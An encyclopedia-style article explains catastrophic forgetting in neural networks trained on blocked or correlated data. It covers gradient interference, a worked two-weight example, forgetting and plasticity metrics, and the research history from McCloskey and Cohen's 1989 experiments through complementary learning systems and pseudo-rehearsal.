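# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks trained on blocked or temporally correlated data

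## Why gradient descent overwrites earlier learning

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid, severe loss of earlier performance when a neural network learns something new. It depends on the order of the training examples. An ordinary network usually learns two tasks if their examples are mixed together, but if it sees all of task A and then all of task B, it often ends up able to do only task B. Researchers have known of the effect since 1989 and still find it in large language models. People forget too, but seldom so completely, and in some experiments they learn better from blocked examples than from mixed ones.

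Catastrophic forgetting results from how a network learns. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out that lack of capacity cannot explain it, since the same network can learn both the old and new tasks when their examples are mixed. They also note that a company with new data cannot simply train its network on that data alone, and that many companies periodically retrain from scratch on all their data, old and new.

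### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes an output, such as a score for each possible label. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, starts with the simplest case, a single output unit that multiplies each input number by its own weight and adds up the results. Larger networks have hidden layers between the input and output. Each unit in a hidden layer computes its own weighted sum, applies a simple nonlinear function to it, and sends the result to the next layer. The pattern of activity that an input produces in these layers is its hidden representation.

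All inputs pass through the same weights. This sharing lets a network recognise a handwritten 3 it has never seen, because it processes the new 3 with the weights it adjusted while learning from other 3s. For the same reason, training on 3s can change the network's response to 8s.

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance the other way:

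new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step many times, usually computing the gradient from one example or a small batch, because using the whole dataset each time would be slow.

### What shuffling does

The gradient from one example is a rough estimate of the gradient for the whole dataset, and shuffling makes that estimate correct on average. The total loss L is the average of the losses on the individual examples, so its gradient ∇L is the average of their gradients. If every example is equally likely to come next, the expected gradient of the next example is therefore exactly ∇L. Single steps are still noisy, and some increase the loss on other examples, but the noise has zero mean and averages out over many small steps.

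Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each example is a fresh random draw from one fixed distribution. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, observe that most supervised learning methods assume i.i.d. data, and that this assumption fails when tasks come in sequence. Suppose half the data belongs to task A and half to task B. The gradient for the whole problem is then ½∇L_A + ½∇L_B. During a block of B, the average gradient is ∇L_B alone, so each step uses an unbiased estimate of the gradient for B, which does not include the loss on A.

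A few terms for the order of examples recur throughout the subject:

- In **blocked training**, all the examples of one task or category come first, then all those of the next.
- In **interleaved training**, examples of different tasks or categories alternate or mix from trial to trial.
- In a **temporally correlated stream**, successive examples resemble each other more than randomly chosen ones would, as the frames of a video do. The stream may or may not have marked tasks.

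van de Ven and colleagues describe all of these with one device, a schedule that gives the probability of each task at each moment. Under i.i.d. sampling the probabilities stay constant. In blocked training they jump between 0 and 1, and a correlated stream can drift anywhere between those extremes, with effects that depend on how long the correlation lasts.

The order of training data can strongly affect accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network with two hidden layers on 20 tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a particular angle. With the data from all tasks shuffled together, average accuracy was 0.83 after one pass and 0.89 after five. When the network trained on the tasks in sequence, average accuracy was 0.53 with one pass per task, and increasing this to five passes lowered it to 0.43.

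### What a step on B does to A

The harm that an update for one task does to performance on another is interference, and a short calculation gives its size. Take a network with its current weights and let it make one gradient step on task B. A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss surface near the current weights by its slope and its curvature, gives the effect on task A:

change in L_A ≈ −η ∇L_A·∇L_B + (η²/2) ∇L_Bᵀ H_A ∇L_B

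L_A is the loss on task A, and ∇L_A and ∇L_B are the gradients of the two losses at the weights before the step. The dot product ∇L_A · ∇L_B is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the gradients point broadly the same way and negative when they oppose each other. H_A is the Hessian of A's loss, a square table of how the slope for each weight changes as each weight moves. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so ∇L_Bᵀ H_A ∇L_B is a single number, which measures how sharply A's loss curves upward along the direction of B's step.

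The slope term, −η ∇L_A·∇L_B, can help or harm, depending on the sign of the dot product. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer as the case where the gradients of two examples have a positive dot product, so learning either one improves the other, and interference as the case where the product is negative, so learning one partly unlearns the other. Both require shared weights, so a network that avoided all interference by keeping its weights separate would also give up transfer.

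In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) apply the same dot product to language models, where it predicts how learning one word in one context changes the model's confidence in another. They distinguish "collision", in which a few strongly opposed updates do sudden damage, from "erosion", in which many weak conflicts add up.

Once the network has fully learned A, its weights are at a minimum of A's loss. The gradient of A's loss is zero there, so the slope term vanishes regardless of B's gradient. Only the curvature term remains, and at a minimum it cannot be negative. To this approximation, a step on B either leaves A's loss unchanged or increases it. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, concluded that a network forgets less when it has reached a wide, gently curved minimum.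 *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends this reasoning to networks that are pretrained for a long time and then trained further on a new task.

A single step on B adds little to A's loss through curvature, because the curvature term contains η² and η is small. But if n steps on B run in roughly the same direction, they move the weights about n times as far and the increase in loss grows with n², so a hundred such steps add about ten thousand times as much as one. Interleaving examples from A interrupts this buildup, because once a step on B has moved the weights off A's minimum, A's gradient is no longer zero and the next example from A moves them back toward it.

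Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured both terms in small networks that learned to separate one pair of image classes and then another. Where accuracy on the old pair had averaged 97 to 99 per cent, the old task's leftover gradient was 2 to 7 per cent as large as the new task's. The slope term still contributed between a tenth and a third of the estimated damage after 20 steps, so treating the old task's gradient as zero is a reasonable but imperfect approximation. In a network that had only half learned the old task, at 78 per cent accuracy, the leftover gradient was 38 to 94 per cent as large as the new task's, and the slope term's share of the damage reached 57 per cent.

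In one of Kwapong's runs on handwritten digits, accuracy on the old pair of digits fell from 99 per cent to about 16 per cent while the network learned the new pair within tens of steps. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the network was putting most of the old digits in the wrong class.

It is less obvious why the curvature term should be large, because a network has many weights and its loss usually curves sharply in only a few directions. Van de Ven and colleagues recount that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. The guess is right for random changes. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved trained networks in random directions and saw negligible forgetting.

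Nearly 10 per cent of the new-task update lay along the 0.06 per cent of directions in which the old task's loss curved most sharply, far more than would be expected of a random update. Updates still partly aligned with such directions when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. An estimate based on curvature tracked the early rise in the old task's loss, whereas an estimate based on slope missed most of the rise and sometimes predicted a fall.

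Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to training on the old task, which leaves weight matrices that transmit signals mainly along a few directions. The new task's gradients pass through the same matrices. Their proof covers deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions, and in these networks one hidden layer is enough to produce the effect. A network without hidden layers does not show the effect but can still forget, because the two tasks' inputs overlap.

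### An example with two weights

A simple case is a single unit with two weights, both initially zero, whose output is the weighted sum of two inputs. Task A has one example, in which the input (1, 1) should give the output 1. Task B also has one example, in which the input (1, 0) should give the output 0. The weights (0, 1) solve both tasks.

Here, each update is a gradient step with its learning rate chosen to fit the current example exactly, which it does with the smallest possible change to the weights. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) shows that a linear model with more weights than it needs, when trained to convergence on a whole task, likewise moves to the nearest of that task's solutions. In the plane of the two weights, the solutions of A form one line, the solutions of B form another, and the lines cross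 at (0, 1).

| Stage | Weights | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Blocked: after ten updates on A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blocked: after ten more on B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Alternating: after one A and one B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Alternating: after two of each | (0, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Alternating: after ten of each | (0, 0.999) | 0.001 | 0 |

In the blocked schedule, only two of the twenty updates change the weights. The first update on A fits A, so the next nine have no error to correct. The first update on B then moves the weights to (0, 0.5), which undoes half of what the unit had learned about A, and the rest of the block does not restore it. Alternation uses the same twenty updates, but each return to A corrects the current error on A. The next update on B undoes half of that correction, so A's error halves every round.

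If the loss is half the squared error, the interference formula gives the increase in A's loss exactly. At (0.5, 0.5), A's gradient is zero, B's gradient is (0.5, 0), and every entry of H_A is 1. With a learning rate of 1, which fits B in one step, the curvature term is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125. After the step, A's loss at (0, 0.5) is ½ × 0.5², which is also 0.125.

Reversing the blocks changes which task is forgotten. Training on B first leaves the weights at (0, 0), and training on A then moves them to (0.5, 0.5), which is perfect for A and wrong by 0.5 for B. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this dependence on order with exact Bayesian updating, which gives the same result in any order. A Bayesian learner tracks the uncertainty in each combination of weights. If it starts with equal uncertainty about both weights and treats the examples as exact, training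 on A fixes their sum at 1 and leaves only their difference uncertain. Training on B then changes only the difference, giving (0, 1). Plain gradient descent keeps the current weights but no record of which combinations A had determined.

As Fusi explains for the single unit, an update on one input changes the unit's response to another in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs. Perpendicular inputs have a dot product of zero, so they do not interfere. If task B had instead required an output of 1 for the input (1, −1), the update would have moved the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), and the output for (1, 1) would still be 1. The same rule applies to each layer of a deep network. In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) preserve the old outputs by restricting weight changes to directions perpendicular to the activity that old inputs produce.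 The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart, which by Evron and colleagues' formula is the angle that causes the most forgetting after a single pass through two tasks.

The problem is harder when two tasks have different targets for the same input. If the target for the input (1, 1) is 1 in A and 0 in B, no weights satisfy both, so no training schedule can help. The learner needs a context cue, an input that indicates which task applies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call this a task descriptor. With a third input that is 0 during A and 1 during B, the weights (0.5, 0.5, −1) solve both tasks.

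The cue makes it possible for the unit to fit both A and B, but training in blocks still causes forgetting. After a block of A followed by a block of B, the unit's error on A is two thirds because the two inputs still overlap heavily. Ten rounds of alternating between A and B reduce that error to about 0.02.

Task identity helps more when it is used to give each task its own outputs. When all of Kwapong's digit pairs shared two outputs, accuracy on the old pair fell by 35 percentage points on average. When each pair had its own outputs and the pair was always known, accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Part of that gain comes from sharing fewer weights rather than from knowing the task.

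### Measuring forgetting

Most studies test the network on every task after each stage of training and put the results in a table. The accuracies below are invented, for three tasks in which guessing scores 0.50.

| | Test on A | Test on B | Test on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After training on B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| After training on C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

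Final accuracy is the average of the bottom row, here 0.75. It measures how well the network performs at the end, but doesn't show whether errors come from forgetting old tasks or failing to learn new ones. In the extreme case given by van de Ven and colleagues, a network that scores 0 on an old task and 100 per cent on a new one has the same average as a network that kept the old task perfectly and learned nothing since.

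Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define backward transfer by comparing each earlier task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the network trained on it. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.60 on task A and from 0.92 to 0.70 on task B, so the average change is −0.26. Large negative values indicate catastrophic forgetting. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) measures forgetting from the best accuracy the network ever had on the task. Training on B had raised accuracy on A to 0.94, so the drop on A counts as 0.34 instead of 0.30, and average forgetting is 0.28. The two measures differ whenever later learning first helps an old task and then harms it.

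Sanati and colleagues object that scores of this kind mix two effects, since new learning can erase some old knowledge while improving the old task in other ways. They propose a test that does not require tasks, in which the learner trains on answers drawn from its own predictions. These answers contain nothing new, so its predictions should stay the same on average, and any shift counts as forgetting. By this standard, neural networks forget a little even on i.i.d. data, and in an experiment with successive tasks, forgetting rose sharply when the task changed. This definition is much broader than the everyday one, because a network can forget in this sense while its accuracy keeps rising. The result therefore does not mean that shuffled training leads to catastrophic forgetting.

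### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network that learns one task after another can also lose plasticity, which means it gets steadily worse at learning new things. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from forgetting, because a network may lose plasticity while retaining what it could do before. In an accuracy table, forgetting appears as a decline down the columns, while loss of plasticity appears as a decline along the diagonal, which records each task's accuracy just after training on it. The diagonal of the invented table runs 0.90, 0.92, 0.96, so that network still learns new tasks well even though it forgets old ones badly.

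A falling diagonal is hard to interpret without a baseline, since later tasks may simply be harder. Chaudhry and colleagues use a reference network that has access to all the data so far. They define intransigence as this network's accuracy on the new task minus the accuracy of the network that learned in sequence. They found that forgetting and intransigence usually trade off, because a network whose weights are held close to their old values forgets less but also learns less, while freeing the weights has the opposite effect.

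The causes of plasticity loss remain unsettled. Researchers have linked it to shrinking gradients, growing weights and less varied hidden representations, but no single factor accounts for every case. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that, on four benchmarks, networks stay able to learn far longer when one task blends gradually into the next than when tasks switch abruptly, as in most experiments on plasticity loss.

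## 1989–1993: the first demonstrations

In the 1980s many psychologists used neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. They trained most of these networks by backpropagation, which computes the gradient for every layer by working backwards from the error at the output, and they usually mixed all the examples together from the start. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen objected that people often learn things in sequence. They trained a network on one set of facts after another and found that it forgot the earlier facts as it learned the new ones, which they called catastrophic interference.

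### The addition experiment

Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989) describes the network that McCloskey and Cohen trained to add single digits. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Twelve input units coded each of the two digits, and the other four coded the operation, such as plus or times. Half the output units coded the tens column of the answer and half coded the last digit. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, shifted one place along from those for the previous digit, so the codes for 1 and 2 shared two units, those for 1 and 3 shared one, and those for 1 and 4 shared none.

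This coding makes the inputs for related sums very similar. The sums 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 share the plus sign and five of their six active digit units. Their answers, 06 and 07, also share five of six active units. Training on one sum therefore changes nearly the same weights that the other uses.

The network first learned the 17 sums that contain a 1 (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9). After about 35 passes, every output was within 0.1 of its target. McCloskey and Cohen then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 2 and kept testing it on the first set. They counted an answer as correct if the output was closer to the pattern for the right answer than to any other answer's pattern. Hetherington and Seidenberg report that, by this measure, accuracy on the first set fell from 100 per cent to 57 per cent after one pass through the second set and to 30 per cent after two. Performance got worse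 at first even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

Other accounts of the experiment give different figures, with accuracy at 20 per cent within the first five passes, 1 per cent after five more, and zero by the fifteenth. The two sets of figures probably describe the same fall at different points, though they may be based on different criteria for a correct answer. A replication by Hetherington and Seidenberg supports this reading. They rebuilt the network, trained it on 16 ones sums and then on 16 different twos sums, and averaged five runs. The number of ones sums it got right fell from 16 to 8.6 (54 per cent) after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 (18 per cent) after five.

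The replication used McCloskey and Cohen's learning rate of 0.25. Hetherington and Seidenberg note that a standard handbook recommended about 0.036 for a network with 28 inputs, but they did not test whether this smaller rate would have reduced the drop in performance.

### People and word lists

Psychologists already knew that new learning can impair a person's memory of earlier learning, an effect they called retroactive interference. To compare a network with people, McCloskey and Cohen simulated an experiment that Barnes and Underwood had published in 1959. As McLaren (1993) describes the procedure in *APECS*, people learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", until they got all of them right. Then they learned a second list, which paired the same syllables with new adjectives, until they got more than 90 per cent right. When asked for the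 first list, they recalled about half of it. Control groups suggested that the passage of time alone did not explain the loss.

Because the same syllable has a different answer in each list, McCloskey and Cohen added a context cue, a group of input units that showed which list applied. With this cue, a network that alternated between the lists learned both perfectly. When it learned them in sequence, even a little training on the second list wiped out nearly all of the first, before the network got any of the second list right. This happened whether each word was represented by a single unit or by a pattern across many units.

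McLaren trained a smaller network on lists of two pairs and examined its weights to see why the cue did not help. While the network learns the first list, "dax" always means "regal", so it does not need to make that answer depend on the list. When the second list begins, "regal" becomes an error every time "dax" appears, and the network suppresses it. Restoring the first list's cue does not undo the suppression. If the lists alternate from the start, the network has to learn weights that use the syllable and the cue together.

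Barnes and Underwood had designed the task to produce interference, and people also forgot half a list, while the network forgot almost all of it.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar problem in encoder networks, which learn to reproduce each input at their output. Ratcliff trained the networks on items one after another and treated a good copy as a sign that the network recognised the item. The networks quickly forgot even items they had learned well. Their ability to tell studied items from new ones also either declined with further learning or rose and then fell, whereas people usually recognise a list better when they study it for longer. One likely reason is that a network that becomes good at copying in general also copies new items well.

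### Whether strict blocking was to blame

Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted that the collapse was real but doubted that it would matter much outside strictly blocked training. They first tested whether the ones addition facts had really disappeared from the weights. A person who cannot recall a list may still relearn it faster than they would learn a new one, an effect Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885 and called savings.

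In the savings test, the network trained for 40 passes on the ones and then 40 on the twos, after which it got only 12.5 per cent of the ones right. It then trained on a mixture of the ones and a new set, the threes. Over the first 25 passes through the mixture, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A fresh network trained on the same mixture learned both sets equally well, so the threes were no harder. The first network had therefore retained some trace of the ones after training on the twos.

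The size of that trace is less clear. Accuracy on the ones rose to 86.3 per cent after three passes and 97.5 per cent after five, but over those five passes the network performed about as well on the threes, which it had never seen. Much of the early speed probably came from its general practice at addition, and the evidence of savings comes from the longer comparison.

Relearning time soon became a common measure of forgetting. In *Reducing retroactive interference in connectionist models of recognition memory*, for example, Tetewsky, Shultz and Buckingham (1993) applied it to an expanded version of Ratcliff's first experiment.

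If a few reminders can restore old sums, occasionally returning to them during teaching should prevent the collapse. Hetherington and Seidenberg argued that schools already do this, since arithmetic books keep including old problems as they introduce new ones. They tried a schedule of five overlapping stages, each ten epochs long. The table shows how many times the network went through each set of 13 sums in every epoch.

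| Stage | Ones | Twos | Threes | Fours | Fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each new set of sums briefly lowered performance on the ones sums, which then recovered quickly. Training dropped the ones at stage 5 and continued on other sums for 35 epochs (2,730 trials), after which the network still got 91 per cent of the ones right. In the strictly blocked version, five passes through the twos had cut accuracy on the ones to below 20 per cent.

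The comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap, because the ones received 60 passes in this schedule and 40 in the blocked schedule. All the sets also follow the rules of addition, so practice on the threes and fours may have helped preserve the ones. Hetherington and Seidenberg described their simulations as single points in a very large space of possible models. They also conceded that their argument about schools did not answer Ratcliff, because a recognition experiment does present its items in strict sequence.

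Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, tested presentation schedules on material with no rules to learn. Each run used ten new patterns of eight random numbers between 0 and 1, scaled to a standard length. A network with eight inputs, five hidden units and eight outputs learned to reproduce them. Murre scored each copy by its correlation with the original and trained until the correlation passed 0.99. An untrained network already scored 0.863 on average, because all the numbers were positive and even a poor copy pointed in roughly the same direction as the original.

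Murre compared four schedules, with 100 runs of each version:

- In strict sequence, the network learned one pattern at a time and never returned to it. At the end, its recall of earlier patterns was worse than an untrained network's.
- In strict blocks, it learned five patterns together and then the other five. The first five suffered considerably, though less than in strict sequence.
- With a moving window, it practised each new pattern together with the most recent ones. Wider windows helped, but even with the widest, which kept the last four patterns in practice, it did hardly better than with strict blocks.
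- With random rehearsal, it practised each new pattern together with a fixed number of earlier ones, drawn at random from everything learned so far. Three or four rehearsed patterns were enough to reduce interference strongly.

The last schedule, which drew old patterns at random, involved no more total rehearsal than the moving window. But it could return to any pattern at any time, whereas the window permanently dropped each pattern once it had moved past. Overlapping stages had worked well for addition, where the later sums resembled the earlier ones, but a similar schedule gave little protection to unrelated patterns.

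Random rehearsal is an early form of replay, in which a network retrains on stored or regenerated past examples mixed with new ones. Murre likened it to the way people silently repeat a list, but admitted that the simulation assumed perfect access to every old pattern. A learner can rehearse a forgotten pattern only if it keeps a copy elsewhere.

### Overlapping hidden representations

The schedules avoided the collapse, but the reason for its severity remained unexplained. *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) proposed that the collapse resulted directly from overlap between hidden representations. In a standard network, many hidden units respond to every input, so learning a new item changes weights that most old items use.

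French measured the overlap of two hidden representations by taking the smaller of the two activities at each unit and averaging over the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), this gives (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. The patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) are perpendicular and have no overlap, so they do not interfere in the output weights.

Overlap between representations causes forgetting only when the network also has an error to correct. Backpropagation changes an output weight in proportion to the activity of the hidden unit that feeds it and to the error at the output. If the network already gives nearly the right answer to a new item, the update is small even when the representations overlap heavily. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a summary of a 1993 workshop, French described forgetting as worst when high overlap combines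 with a large output error.

To reduce overlap, French used a method called activation sharpening, which concentrates each representation in a few units. On every training step, the method picks out the k most active hidden units and moves their activity slightly towards 1, while moving the rest slightly towards 0:

chosen units: new activity = old activity + α(1 − old activity)

other units: new activity = old activity − α × old activity

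The number α sets the strength of the sharpening, and French used 0.2. The method treats the difference between the old and new activity as an error, adjusts the weights from the inputs to the hidden units accordingly, and then applies ordinary backpropagation. Over many steps, the hidden layer develops representations with a few strongly active units and many nearly inactive ones, and the weights leaving a nearly inactive unit hardly change.

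French tested this in a network with eight inputs, eight hidden units and eight outputs. The network learned eleven associations and then a new one. French then counted the training cycles the network needed to relearn one of the original eleven, and averaged the count over 20 runs.

| Units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| None (standard backpropagation) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
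| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the longer averages may be too low. The runs also measured only how quickly a network relearns an association after forgetting it. A network that needs 53 cycles has kept more of the association than one that needs 330, but it still cannot produce the correct answer without retraining. Relearning time broadly rose with the measured overlap, which supports the account.

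French suggested, as a rule of thumb, sharpening the smallest number of units that allows a distinct combination for every item, and the best setting agrees with this. One active unit out of eight gives only eight combinations, too few for eleven associations, while two active units give 28. Concentrating activity in few units also limits the method, because it leaves fewer distinct patterns to use. At the 1993 workshop, French reported that sharpening did not work for large data sets.

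French also expected sharpening to make networks worse at generalizing to unseen inputs, because generalization depends on the same sharing that causes interference. At the extreme, a look-up table stores each item in its own place, so new items never interfere with old ones, but it has no output for an input that is not in the table. French concluded in 1991 that the trade-off was inevitable.

Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist who spoke at the workshop, disagreed in part. According to French's summary, Lewandowsky's simulations showed that sharpening could reduce interference without harming generalization. Generalization suffered in another kind of network, whose hidden units each respond to a fixed, narrow region of possible inputs, when designers removed the overlap between those regions. The harm to generalization therefore depends on how a method separates the representations. From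 1995, the conflict between sharing and separating representations was the starting point for a theory of two memory systems in the brain.

McLaren's remedy, APECS, separates the word pairs by giving each hidden unit its own learning rate and making the units compete, so that one unit handles each pair. When a pair's answer no longer applies, the network makes that unit harder to activate and leaves its outgoing weights mostly unchanged. The network learned both eight-pair lists in sequence and met the strict 0.1 criterion on every pair. But the lists were arbitrary, so there was nothing to generalize, and a network with one unit per pair is close to a look-up table.

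Enlarging the hidden layer did not reduce forgetting in these early experiments. Murre repeated the strict sequence with 20 hidden units instead of five and found slightly worse recall, and Hetherington and Seidenberg got essentially the same results with 13, 25 and 50 units. Murre argued that about half the hidden units respond to any given pattern, whatever the size of the layer, so doubling the layer roughly doubles the number of units that two patterns share. By Murre's analysis, as few as two shared active units could be enough to erase an old pattern almost completely. These networks were small and started from random weights, and later studies of large pretrained models have qualified this finding.

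Murre argued that every successful remedy of the period worked by reducing the overlap between hidden representations. Sharpening fits this account well. Coding inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, as some researchers did, also fits, because it makes the input patterns overlap less. Two random patterns of 0s and 1s have a positive dot product on average, while the average for two random patterns of −1s and 1s is zero. Rehearsal is weaker evidence, because practising an old item corrects its errors directly, whether or not it also separates the representations.

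### Networks with prior knowledge

All these networks started with random weights and no prior training. In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington first trained a network on a large sample of items from the domain, then gave it new items of the same type in sequence. The interference, measured by savings, virtually disappeared.

French's workshop summary gives Hetherington's explanation, which extends the overlap account. Earlier knowledge constrains how the network represents each new item, and the new representations overlap less than they would in an untrained network. Prior learning may also help by reducing the error on new items. If a domain is regular, the network learns most of its rules from a good sample, so a new item requires only a small update.

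Pretraining also makes the comparison with people fairer. Barnes and Underwood's participants had used language all their lives before they learned that "dax" went with "regal", while McCloskey and Cohen's network had learned nothing before its first list. However, McRae and Hetherington's result concerns highly structured material. The pairs in Barnes and Underwood's lists were arbitrary, so knowing some pairs did not help predict others, yet people still remembered about half of the first list.

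## From 1995: two memory systems in the brain

The early remedies required one network to share representations so that it could generalize, but also to separate them so that it would not forget. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed that the brain divides these conflicting jobs between two systems. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly with overlapping representations. The hippocampus, a much smaller structure deep in the temporal lobe, learns quickly with separate representations and gradually trains the neocortex on what it has stored. Researchers call this complementary learning systems theory.

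### A fast learner and a slow learner

The theory began with studies of amnesia. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described HM, a patient who had undergone surgery to remove large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of the brain. HM could hardly form new memories of events and had also lost those from the weeks and months before the operation, but older memories and general intelligence seemed intact. Patients with similar damage can still learn skills through practice, and they judge as well as other people whether a new item belongs with a set they have studied.

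McClelland and colleagues explained this pattern in four steps:

1. An event produces activity across the neocortex and slightly changes the connections there. After one exposure, the change is too small for a person to recall an arbitrary combination, such as two unrelated words.
2. The same activity reaches the hippocampus in compressed form. Few hippocampal neurons fire at once, and each responds to a particular combination of elements, so even similar events produce patterns with little overlap. Large, rapid changes can therefore store one event without damaging others.
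3. When part of the event comes up again, the hippocampus completes the stored pattern and reinstates the whole event in the neocortex.
4. Reinstatement also happens during rest and sleep. Each time, the neocortex changes a little more, until it can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

The last step gives the neocortex interleaved training, because even an event that happens only once reaches it repeatedly, mixed with other material. Meanwhile the hippocampal memory fades, so details specific to one event often disappear before the neocortex has learned them, whereas features common to many events survive. McClelland and colleagues suggested that this is why long-term memories tend to keep the gist.

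They also gave a statistical reason for slow learning. Suppose a connection has to learn how strongly two units tend to be active together, measured by the average product of their activities a₁ and a₂. A simple rule moves the weight w part of the way towards the latest value:

change in w = ε(a₁a₂ − w)

If the learning rate ε is 1, each experience replaces everything before it. If ε is small, w becomes a running average over many experiences. For independent examples, this average eventually becomes as precise as a plain average of (2 − ε)/ε examples, which is 19 when ε is 0.1 and 199 when it is 0.01. During a long block, however, the average comes to reflect only the examples in that block.

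### The penguin simulation

To illustrate the problem, McClelland and colleagues used a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about living things. One group of input units stood for concepts such as robin, salmon and oak, and another for the relations "is a", "is", "can" and "has". Given "robin" and "can", the network had to switch on the outputs "grow", "move" and "fly". Each concept input first passed through a layer of eight units, whose activity was the network's representation of that concept.

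The network trained for 500 passes through the facts in interleaved order. After 25 passes the representations had no sensible grouping, and oak was closer to canary than to pine. By 200 passes plants had separated from animals, and by 500 trees had also separated from flowers, and birds from fish.

These overlapping representations let the network generalize. McClelland and colleagues added a sparrow and taught the network only what kind of thing it was, mixing this fact with the old ones. The network learned to represent the sparrow similarly to the robin and canary, so it could also answer questions about what a sparrow can do and what it has.

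They then taught the trained network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. In one version, which they called focused learning, the network saw only the penguin facts, as in blocked training. In the other, it saw the penguin facts interleaved with everything it had learned before. The learning rate was the same in both.

With focused learning, the network learned about the penguin quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly because fish swim, while its answers about birds became much worse. With interleaved learning, the network needed more presentations of the penguin facts but learned them with very little harm to its older knowledge.

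McClelland and colleagues also pointed to a possible parallel in real brains. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich had told them that highly repetitive movements made neurons in sensory cortex respond more similarly and led to a loss of coordination in the limb. Therapy that interleaved different exercises could correct the problem in monkeys and people.

### Rehearsal without stored data

French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, tested whether slow learning could prevent forgetting without interleaving. A small network learned to reproduce twelve patterns and then learned two new associations that clashed with them. Even with learning rates as low as 0.0001, it reproduced no more than 1 per cent of the old patterns exactly, and relearning them took as long as learning them the first time. Lowering the learning rate did not help because the network then needed more steps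 to fit the new associations.

French presented this as an objection to the 1995 theory, although McClelland and colleagues had called for interleaving as well as slow learning. French's more serious question was where the old examples come from. People keep seeing cars and children, but French had not seen a grandfather's kitchen table for twenty years and still remembered it vividly.

In 1995, Anthony Robins had proposed an answer called pseudo-rehearsal. Before learning something new, the network receives random inputs and produces an output for each one. These input-output pairs, or pseudopatterns, record roughly how the network behaves then. The network trains on them together with the new material, so it rehearses its old behaviour without any of the original data. Ans and Rousset report that the method significantly reduced retroactive interference in several of Robins's sequential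 tasks.

French built pseudo-rehearsal into a network with two parts, loosely modelled on the two brain systems. One part stored old knowledge and generated the pseudopatterns. The other learned these pseudopatterns along with each new item, and its weights then replaced those of the first part.

In one test, the network learned to identify the party of 20 members of the US Congress from their voting records, one member at a time. With ordinary backpropagation, its output after the last member was within 0.2 of the target for about 40 per cent of them. Adding five pseudopatterns to each new item raised this to 65 per cent, and adding 50 raised it to 85 per cent. The pseudopatterns also led the network to represent each category with fewer active hidden units. French's earlier sharpening method was designed to produce this effect, but here it emerged without a special rule.

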